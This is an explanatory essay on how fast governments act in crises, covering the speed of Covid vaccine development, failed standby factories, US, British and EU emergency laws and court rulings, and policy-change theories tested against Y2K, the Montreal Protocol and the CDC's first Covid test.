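In 1990 American researchers injected mRNA, the genetic material in Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein the mRNA coded for. But the body destroys loose mRNA quickly and reacts to it with inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that altering one of its chemical building blocks largely prevents the inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny droplets of fat to carry mRNA into cells.

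BioNTech and Moderna then each spent about a decade on investor-funded research without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, and BioNTech lost about €180 million in 2019 alone. Even in March 2020, it was not obvious that mRNA would be a fast option. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2* warned that mRNA vaccines might need extra time for quality standards and safety checks because none had reached the market.

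The design of the spike protein came from research on MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that appeared in 2012. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. In 2017 researchers found they could lock the MERS spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a 2019 review, reports that the locked spike produced broader and stronger antibody responses than the natural one. Most approved Covid vaccines use the same two changes, according to *Proscan*.

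Companies also had places to run their trials. Pfizer had a worldwide network of sites and a long partnership with ICON, a firm that runs trials for drug companies. Pfizer enrolled 30,000 people in the first 54 days of its study, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. For Moderna and several other companies, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) combined four existing trial networks, which it had built mostly for HIV research.

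The government also already had a buyer, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to pay for the late, expensive stages of developing drugs and vaccines for emergencies. BARDA could make large payments in advance, and in 2016 it promised Moderna up to $125 million for work on a Zika vaccine. But its budget was small before the pandemic. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, report that it had authority to spend less than $3 billion between 2014 and 2018. By the spring of 2021, its Covid contracts came to $26.5 billion.

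### Where the eleven months went

The table compares CEPI's figures for ordinary vaccine development with those for 2020. The first two rows give dates for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and the others describe the fastest Covid vaccines generally. The usual times are rough because CEPI based them on only four earlier vaccines.

| Stage | Usual time | In 2020 | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
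| Design, first batches and animal tests | About a year or more | 103 days | mRNA method, spike design, BioNTech's production line for cancer treatments |
| Early human trials | About two years or more | 95 days | Safety data from other mRNA products |
| Final trial | 26 to 48 months | About 4 months | Trial sites and contractors |
| Filing and review | 12 months | Under a month | Emergency powers |
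| Waiting between steps | About 12 months | Under 3 weeks | Very little |

The usual times add up to seven to nine years. Pfizer and BioNTech took 326 days to reach their first authorisation, in Britain, so they saved six to eight years. About nine months of that saving, or roughly a tenth, came from faster design and production, which the earlier research made possible. If the quick early trials are also attributed to that research, its share rises to 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the rest came from money, from a virus that was infecting people fast enough to finish a trial, and from managers and regulators who did not leave work waiting.

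An early lead could also be lost. Moderna made its first batch of vaccine 42 days after scientists shared the virus's sequence and injected its first volunteer on day 63, more than five weeks before BioNTech. Yet both companies began their final trials on 27 July. Moderna ran its early trials separately, which took 19 weeks, while Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates at once in a combined trial, which took 13 weeks.

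Judging by when the first non-mRNA vaccines were authorised, the mRNA research may have brought the first proven vaccine forward by four to eleven weeks, a surprisingly small gain for thirty years of work. Britain authorised AstraZeneca's viral-vector vaccine on 30 December 2020, four weeks after Pfizer's. In the United States the first non-mRNA vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, came eleven weeks after Pfizer's. The mRNA vaccines performed better in their trials, however, with efficacies of about 95 and 94 per cent according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*.

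This comparison still does not show what an unprepared country would have achieved, because the rival vaccines also relied on earlier work. Before the pandemic, CEPI had promised up to $19 million for work on Oxford University's viral vector, which was later used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. The Chinese company Sinopharm used killed virus, a method that is generations old, and started its final trial twelve days before Pfizer and Moderna did. Stabilising the spike mainly strengthened the immune response and probably saved little time, since AstraZeneca used the natural spike.

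BARDA's contribution is the hardest to measure in days saved. Pfizer finished first without BARDA's development money, so the agency's support cannot explain the eleven-month record. That support mattered much more for Moderna's large trial and for the number of doses other companies could make.

CEPI thinks better preparation could cut vaccine development to 100 days if researchers already have a well-tested prototype vaccine for a closely related virus. For less familiar viruses, it expects 150 to 180 days, or 200 to 230. These are projections from an organisation that raises money for preparedness, and much of the gain would come from accepting less evidence. In the fastest scenario, regulators would let high-risk people have the vaccine before a trial had shown that it prevented disease. CEPI estimates that if regulators kept their 2020 standards, development would take 250 to 300 days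 even with the best methods of every developer combined.

### The standby factories

The US government had also prepared factories, which did much worse. After the 2009 influenza pandemic exposed problems, HHS set up three centres in 2012 to make drugs and vaccines in an emergency, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*. GAO reports that the centres had produced only small batches before Covid and then had trouble producing reliably on a larger scale.

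One of them belonged to Emergent BioSolutions, which had a plant called Bayview in Baltimore. On 1 April 2020 a BARDA review found substantial evidence that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. That month, FDA inspectors found that workers had not been trained for their particular jobs. The government gave Emergent a $628 million contract in May anyway, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. In June an Emergent executive wrote privately that it was "a huge understatement" to say the company's quality systems had room to improve.

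Emergent hired quickly and acknowledged that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience. By the end of November it had lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbes, and AstraZeneca had to send its own people to help find the cause. In March 2021 Emergent told the government that it had contaminated millions of doses by mixing up material from the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Production stopped from April to July.

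The staff report put the waste at nearly 400 million doses. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, raised the total to 525 million that August. Emergent objected, in a statement quoted in Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*, that unfinished batches do not easily convert into doses. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses from the plant. The government paid $330 million before ending the contract.

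The arrangement did save time on paperwork. According to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, BARDA reserved space at two of the centres through nearly $900 million in non-competitive awards because it feared that private customers would take the space first. Texas A&M CIADM, another of the three centres, describes its own selection as an important success. But a quick contract with a plant that is not ready can be worse than a slower one, because it uses up scarce ingredients and inspectors' time.

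BioNTech adapted a production line that it was already using for experimental cancer treatments, and had its first batches within a week. The important difference from Emergent was probably that BioNTech's line was in regular use. Emergent had the building, but too few of its staff had ever made a vaccine on the scale required.

### Stockpiles, rankings and rehearsals

The failure to maintain supplies was even simpler. The government had handed out tens of millions of N95 masks from the national stockpile in 2009 and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

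Formal measures of preparedness did not show how badly some countries would fare in the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second, and both then had high death rates for rich countries. A 2022 analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that preparedness scores had little connection with infection or death rates, while countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. But a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, which adjusted for age and unreported deaths, found that countries ranked higher on the index did better on average, with the United States a clear exception. The index may therefore measure a country's resources fairly well but be a poor guide to whether its leaders will use them.

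Rehearsal had the same limitation. From January to August 2019, HHS practised for an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Officials had little time to fix these problems, many of which recurred months later. Warp Speed then bypassed the official coordinating body.

Of the preparations made in advance, knowledge stayed useful most reliably. The spike design cost almost nothing to store, and any company could read about it. The Fed could likewise reuse its lending designs from 2008. Trained people stayed useful when they had regular work, as the staff of the HIV trial networks did. Factories needed trained people to run them, and plans helped only if officials chose to follow them.

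### A larger research system than in 1940

Gross and Sampat's comparison with the Second World War helps separate the value of earlier science from the value of a large research system. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) mostly had to rely on existing basic science because the war left no time for more. By 2019 the federal research budget was over $130 billion a year, about fifty times OSRD's peak budget after adjusting for inflation, while the economy had grown only about tenfold. When Covid arrived, many researchers began studying it, often without being asked, and they had written more than 130,000 articles by April 2021.

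The system's size also made it harder to coordinate, and many teams ran separate trials of hydroxychloroquine. NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, found its usual review of proposals too slow and began by adding money to existing grants. It eventually spent about $4 billion on Covid research, far less than BARDA.

Gross and Sampat suggest that established agencies may find it harder to change direction than small ones, but they caution that they do not know why officials chose BARDA, and politics may have played a part. Both crisis responses drew on existing knowledge. Bush noted in 1945 that most wartime inventions had relied on basic knowledge that already existed, so a mature research system was not necessary for such a head start, although having one made it more likely that somebody had already studied the problem.

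### What happens when the money stops

Preparedness budgets tend to shrink between emergencies. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that funding for the only federal programme for preparing hospitals fell fairly steadily from 2003 to 2018.

The decline came faster after Covid. In May 2022 NIH committed about $577 million to nine centres that would look for drugs against viruses with pandemic potential, according to *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. NIH ended the programme less than three years later. In *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist* (Walsh, 2025), Chanda, who ran one of the centres, said an email arrived at 12:52 p.m. on 24 March 2025 saying his grant would end at 5 p.m. that day.

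In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled nearly $500 million of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects. He argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections and that the money should go to other types of vaccine. Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Kennedy's argument does not address the main advantage of mRNA vaccines in an emergency, which is that developers can redesign them quickly.

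Some mRNA research continued. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) counted 178 active NIH grants worth $1.65 billion in late 2025. That total includes money from grants dating back to 1997, so it does not measure current spending.

Fewer people and offices now support the research. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports that NIH has lost about a fifth of its workforce since January 2025, and that the White House pandemic office, which opened in 2023, has been idle since June 2025. In early 2026, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute were ordered to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations disrupt hundreds of clinical trials* reports that cancelled grants affected more than 74,000 trial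 participants. Nobody can measure how much slower the next response will be, but trial networks were among the preparations that had worked.

*Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation* describes a survey of 85 experts on CEPI's 100-day goal. Two-thirds named unstable funding as the biggest obstacle. Respondents thought prototype vaccines and trial networks were realistic near-term goals, and manufacturing capacity much less so.

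Ordinary sales could keep some of that capacity in use without emergency budgets. Moderna has developed an mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, which would give its plants and staff regular work. Alvarado (2026) reports in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that the FDA refused to review the vaccine earlier in 2026, then changed course. The agency's outside advisers supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

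## Emergency laws that already exist and what they permit

A government can also prepare for a crisis by enacting a standing emergency authority, a legal power that lets an official act once a stated condition is met. It costs almost nothing to keep, and an official can use it on the first day, as the Fed did with Section 13(3). But legislators have to choose the wording years earlier, without knowing what the crisis will be.

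### Five parts of an emergency power

Each of these laws has five parts: the trigger, or the condition that must hold before anyone can use the power; who decides whether it holds; what that person may then do; how long the power lasts; and who can review it. A strict trigger does little to limit the power if the other parts are loose. For example, requiring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" hardly restrains a president who alone decides what counts as one.

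| US law | Trigger | Who decides | What it permits | How long | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A "national emergency", which the act does not define | President | Use of special powers in more than 100 other laws | One year, renewable | Congress, subject to a veto; courts rarely question the declaration |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat", mainly from abroad | President | Blocking or regulating dealings in which foreigners have an interest | As long as the national emergency | Congress, subject to a veto; courts can rule on each measure |
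| Defense Production Act (1950), priority orders | Need to "promote the national defense" | President, usually through departments | Putting government orders ahead of others | Until the act expires | Congress at each renewal; courts |
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | A public health emergency | Health secretary | Grants, contracts, staff transfers, relaxed deadlines | 90 days, renewable | Congress; courts |
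| Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act (2005) | An actual or possible future public health emergency | Health secretary | Protection from most lawsuits over drugs, vaccines and equipment | Secretary sets the date | The act bars courts from reviewing the declaration |

### National emergencies and economic powers

The National Emergencies Act mainly lets the president activate powers in other laws by declaring an emergency and naming those laws. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a simple vote of both chambers, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes bind the executive only if the president has a chance to veto them. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

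Presidents most often declare a national emergency to activate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US financial sanctions. The law lets a president investigate, block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. For example, the president can freeze a foreign bank's American accounts on the day of the declaration, without first asking Congress or a judge.

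### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act revived the wartime ratings system and now has three titles in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I covers priority orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers. Title VII also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

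Suppose a factory makes 100 filters a week and has promised all of them to flu vaccine makers. A government contractor producing a pandemic vaccine then orders 60 filters a week. The order carries a priority rating, a delivery date and a signed statement that it serves national defence. The factory normally has up to 15 working days to reply. It must accept if it can deliver on time, even though this leaves only 40 filters a week for its existing customers. It must also put the rating on its own orders for materials, so that suppliers fill those orders first.

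The Defense Production Act protects the filter maker if the flu-vaccine company sues over the 60 filters it did not receive. If the filter maker wilfully ignores the order, it faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum as under the wartime Controlled Materials Plan. There are now only two ratings, DO and the higher DX, which officials reserve for a few programmes. This makes it harder for every order to become a top priority, as happened in 1942. But the factory still makes only 100 filters, and expanding production would take Title III money and time.

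### The act's current status

Most of the Defense Production Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September, delayed the expiry by ten weeks (Congressional Record, 2026).

Congress has always authorized the Defense Production Act for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The original act had seven titles, and Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. Most of the act lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during that gap, though they could arguably still place rated orders under existing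 ones.

A bill in the House would renew the act until September 2031. It would also limit priority orders to dealing with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present the president can issue them whenever he or she thinks national defence requires it. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

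### Public health declarations and liability

Covid-19 required several health declarations because no single one activates every emergency power. On 31 January 2020, the US health secretary declared a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. That let the department move staff and money and relax some deadlines, but it did not allow anyone to use an unapproved vaccine, which needed the FDA's separate emergency procedure. It also did not close shops or schools, which state and local governments did under their own laws.

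In March 2020 the secretary also issued a declaration under the PREP Act. It protects those who make, distribute or administer a listed product from nearly all injury claims, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Congress had learned the value of settling liability in advance from the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, which had to wait for a special law because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers.

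People who suffer serious injuries can apply to a federal compensation fund, usually within a year of receiving the product. By 2025 they had filed more than 13,000 claims over Covid products, and the fund had paid a few dozen. The section 319 emergency declaration ended in May 2023, but the secretary has extended the PREP Act declaration, and with it the legal protection, to the end of 2029. The protection probably sped up the supply of vaccines, but left the few people they seriously harmed worse off.

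### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 permits far more than any of these US laws, but for a much shorter time. Ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property and banning travel. They can do so only when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, the need is urgent, and existing laws are too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act, and courts can overturn them.

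The British government did not use this act for Covid-19. Ministers argued that its conditions were not met because they had time for ordinary legislation, and Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act in under a week. But the government imposed England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020 under a public health law from 1984, and the House of Commons did not vote on those rules until 4 May. The 2004 act would have required a vote within seven days, but its stricter safeguards have little effect when the government can choose a looser law.

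The EU's emergency clause, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets member governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when essential supplies run short. The European Commission must propose the measures, and a weighted majority of governments can pass them. The European Parliament has no vote, and the clause sets no time limit, though EU courts can review the measures. Governments used it to finance advance purchases of Covid vaccines, and in 2022 to agree on cuts in gas consumption 16 days after the Commission proposed them. In 2025 they used it to set up €150 billion of defence loans, and the European Parliament went to court over its exclusion.

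### What courts do when a president stretches a power

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike. The Defense Production Act still had a title that let the government requisition property, but the government called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied on his general powers as president instead. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, by six votes to three, and the steelworkers then struck for 53 days.

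Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the most influential part of the steel case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman had a very weak case.

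In later cases the government did have a statute, and the dispute was over how much it covered. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with at least 100 workers to require Covid vaccination, or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA used a 1970 law that lets it skip public consultation when workers face a "grave danger". On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule, again by six to three. The majority reasoned that OSHA could regulate workplace dangers, but Covid was a danger people faced everywhere. The dissenting justices cited OSHA's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. On the same day the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funds, because the law behind that requirement more clearly covered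 it.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He raised one set of tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent in less than a week, and to 125 per cent a day later. Two educational toy companies sued on 22 April 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying them.

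On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not think this included the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. IEEPA's long list of specific powers does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used the law to impose them.

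Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political importance. They wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency laws too. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so no majority of the Court has agreed that the doctrine covers emergency laws.

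The Supreme Court stopped the steel seizure 55 days after Truman ordered it and blocked the vaccination rule 69 days after OSHA published it, but it took more than a year to end the first of the tariffs. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. Courts can act faster, as when an appeals court suspended the vaccination rule a day after its publication, but a company facing an emergency order cannot count on a ruling in time to help.

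### Broad and narrow wording

Broad wording lets officials deal with problems that legislators did not foresee. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for the Korean War, but both the Trump and Biden administrations could use it immediately to speed up vaccine production. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. A law that covered only steel, copper and aluminium would not have allowed either use.

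The same breadth can invite misuse, as the act's recent use for energy projects shows. In 2025, Congress set aside $1 billion for the act without specifying its purpose, because of budget rules. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. Vice President JD Vance announced support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for a Senate candidate. The administration had earlier set aside up to $425 million to upgrade coal-fired power plants.

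Officials said that gas supplies were critical to military operations, and a shortage of fuel or electricity could hamper the armed forces. The timing of the announcements does not prove that they chose projects to win votes. But almost any large industry matters to national defence in some way, so the trigger excludes very little. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidise industries they favour. Biden, for instance, used it for clean energy.

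The House bill would do little about this problem, because its new limits apply to priority orders and the energy money comes from Title III. Under that title, the bill would move many decisions from the president to other officials, but it would also let purchases and subsidies above a set threshold go ahead without an act of Congress. Even the limit on priority orders is weaker than it looks, because the president can declare the national emergency it requires.

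When an emergency law is worded narrowly, governments may bypass it. Truman ignored the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act because it was slow, and British ministers turned to a law with fewer safeguards. It may be better to keep the trigger broad but list the permitted actions precisely, make them expire quickly and guarantee a fast court hearing. The tariff ruling strengthens the case for a precise list, because a president who relies on a vague phrase can act the same day but may find out a year later that the law never allowed it.

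## Whether fast action needs a sudden shock and an agreed goal

Officials may not act fast even when the law permits it. Accounts of crisis government often add two further conditions, an acute shock that prompts people to act and an agreed objective that coordinates their efforts. One clear case of a government acting fast without a shock would show that a shock is not necessary, and one clear case of a government failing to act fast despite having both would show that the two are not sufficient.

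### Policy windows and sudden change

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described politics as three separate streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis label problem, policy and politics. Officials notice problems, specialists develop solutions, and the political mood shifts, each at its own pace. A policy window is a short period when the three come together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention moves on too quickly for officials to work out a solution from scratch, so somebody usually needs to have one ready. Vannevar Bush, for example, had his plan for wartime research ready eighteen months before Pearl Harbor.

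Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, argue that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains this through feedback. Negative feedback keeps change slow, for example when groups that benefit from the current rules resist a proposal. With positive feedback, each change encourages the next, as when news coverage prompts hearings that produce more coverage. Baumgartner (2012) points to public budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny but a significant number are radical.

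The budget pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If 95 programmes vary by about 2 per cent a year and five vary by 30 per cent, a chart of all their changes will have the same shape, even if no programme ever switches from small changes to large ones. The chart also cannot show what triggered a large change. Neither theory says the trigger has to be a disaster, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that many sudden, harmful events never lead to a new policy.

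### Shock and goal in four combinations

| | Goal that people could check | No such goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden shock** | Covid vaccines: fast. First US Covid test kit: failed, then took weeks to fix | Covid testing across the United States, February 2020: slow |
| **No sudden shock** | Year 2000 computer repairs: finished on time | Laboratory quality system at a US health agency: unfinished after five or six years |

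The quality system belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which issued a quality manual for its infectious-disease laboratories in 2013 but set no date for following it. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, examined the results in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). CDC staff told the auditors that an agency-wide system had been "evolving" for five or six years and still had no deadline.

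### The Year 2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers had to find and correct the affected programs before 1 January 2000, though nothing had gone badly wrong yet and nobody knew how much would. A Senate committee on the problem admitted in a February 1999 letter that the data needed to predict this did not exist.

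Governments and companies acted anyway. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. In October 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about their repairs in good faith. That December, about 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting, and the White House official in charge later said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. By the next meeting, six months later, nearly all of the more than 170 countries involved had begun a serious national effort.

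The date change caused hundreds of reported faults, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. However, countries that started late also had few failures. Some learned from the early starters, and others set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand. The danger was also smaller than it had seemed. Analysts had expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested 0.001 per cent, or ten in a million.

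The committee still judged the spending necessary, but it had been urging people to do the work for nearly two years. The repairs are good evidence that organisations can act quickly without a disaster to prompt them, but much weaker evidence that the work prevented one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

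| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| March 1985 | Governments agree to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic "ozone hole" |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supports international limits |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations begin |
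| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries sign the treaty |
| March 1988 | Scientists confirm that CFCs are destroying ozone |
| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect |

The treaty came nine months after formal negotiations began, 28 months after the report of the hole, and thirteen years after the first warning.

It is debatable whether the ozone hole counts as a shock. Benedick (2005), who led the US negotiators, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. He calls the treaty preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call the hole a political trigger, because the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not have. Both accounts can be right, because the hole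 alarmed politicians and the public before scientists knew what had caused it.

DuPont's change of position mattered at least as much. In the early 1980s the company had stopped funding research on substitutes because estimates of ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. In June 1986 two of its scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. It made little money on its main CFCs and expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

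DuPont's managers also expected strict US rules if they did nothing. *Clean Air Warrior*, from the environmental group NRDC, says that a legal settlement required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. Rules that applied only in the United States would have helped DuPont's foreign competitors, so the company preferred a treaty and still opposed separate national limits. In 1987 it told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's critical history.

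The negotiators had no agreed objective when they began. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes intense disputes inside the US government as well. The EPA wanted to end CFC production within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty. During the talks, the negotiators settled on the goal of halving production by the end of the century. Countries could therefore move quickly without first sharing a precise goal, as long as they had enough interest in a deal to negotiate one.

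### How the first US coronavirus test failed

The CDC had both a sudden shock and a clear goal when it developed its first Covid test, and the response was extremely fast at first. Within four weeks of China publishing the virus's genome, the CDC was sending test kits to more than 100 laboratories. The FDA authorised the test on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the complete application.

On 10 February ten public laboratories reported that the kits did not work properly. The test looked for three fragments of the virus's genetic material, copying them until there was enough to detect. In many laboratories it gave a positive signal with no virus present. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, the CDC's investigation, found two faults. Synthetic viral material had contaminated one component while it was in a research laboratory for quality checks. In another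 component, two ingredients could stick to each other and start the copying by themselves.

The laboratory in charge normally had two or three scientists and did research, not manufacturing. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Managers constantly asked for progress reports, but nobody supervised the technical work, and the plan had no milestones. Staff used four versions of the quality procedures and shipped kits before finishing the checks. Without a quality system, they had no reliable way to control these changes.

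The government also had no second supplier, as the CDC's test was the only one authorised until 29 February. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reports that there was no federal plan to fill the gap. Many laboratories did not know they could apply to use their own tests. The CDC sent out working kits by 28 February, and its contractors released millions of tests in March.

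South Korea authorised its first Covid test on the same day as the United States but could run more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the difference to earlier emergencies. The US law, a response to the anthrax attacks, focused on getting treatments to people. South Korea wrote its law after a 2015 MERS outbreak and designed it for diagnostic tests. The South Korean law did not cover vaccines, which the country was slower to authorise.

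South Korea had been slow to expand testing during the 2015 MERS outbreak. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that one national agency did all the MERS testing until 30 May, when 17 regional centres joined in, and that the limited capacity may have delayed results. The outbreak's main benefit came five years later, through the changes it prompted. The two countries differ in many other ways, so MERS probably explains only part of the gap.

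### Targets and wishes

Everyone wanted enough Covid tests, but nobody had agreed how many that meant. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven public laboratories were using its test, and that these and its own laboratory were meeting the country's needs. Three days later the association of public health laboratories urged the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Without an agreed number, both sides could believe they were right. A target of, say, 10,000 tests a day by 1 March would have exposed the shortage immediately.

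People who disagree about a policy can still check a useful target in the same way. Unlike the March 1985 agreement to protect the ozone layer, a 50 per cent cut in production met this standard. Engineers repairing computers for 2000 had an even easier check, because they could set a system's clock forward and see whether it still worked.

A precise target can still be wrong. By 1988 it was clear that holding atmospheric chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic ozone hole permanent, so governments had to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

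### Dates and images as substitutes for shock

Defenders of the shock theory can reply that the fixed date for the Year 2000 repairs and the frightening image behind the Montreal talks both served as shocks. They are partly right, since people need some reason to act now instead of next year. But if anything that focuses attention counts as a shock, the theory becomes almost impossible to refute, because a historian can find one behind every fast decision.

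The distinction also matters in practice, because a government can set a deadline but would not want to cause a disaster. Most deadlines are weaker than 1 January 2000, which no legislature could postpone. Companies probably took the EPA's deadline seriously because they believed that rules would follow.

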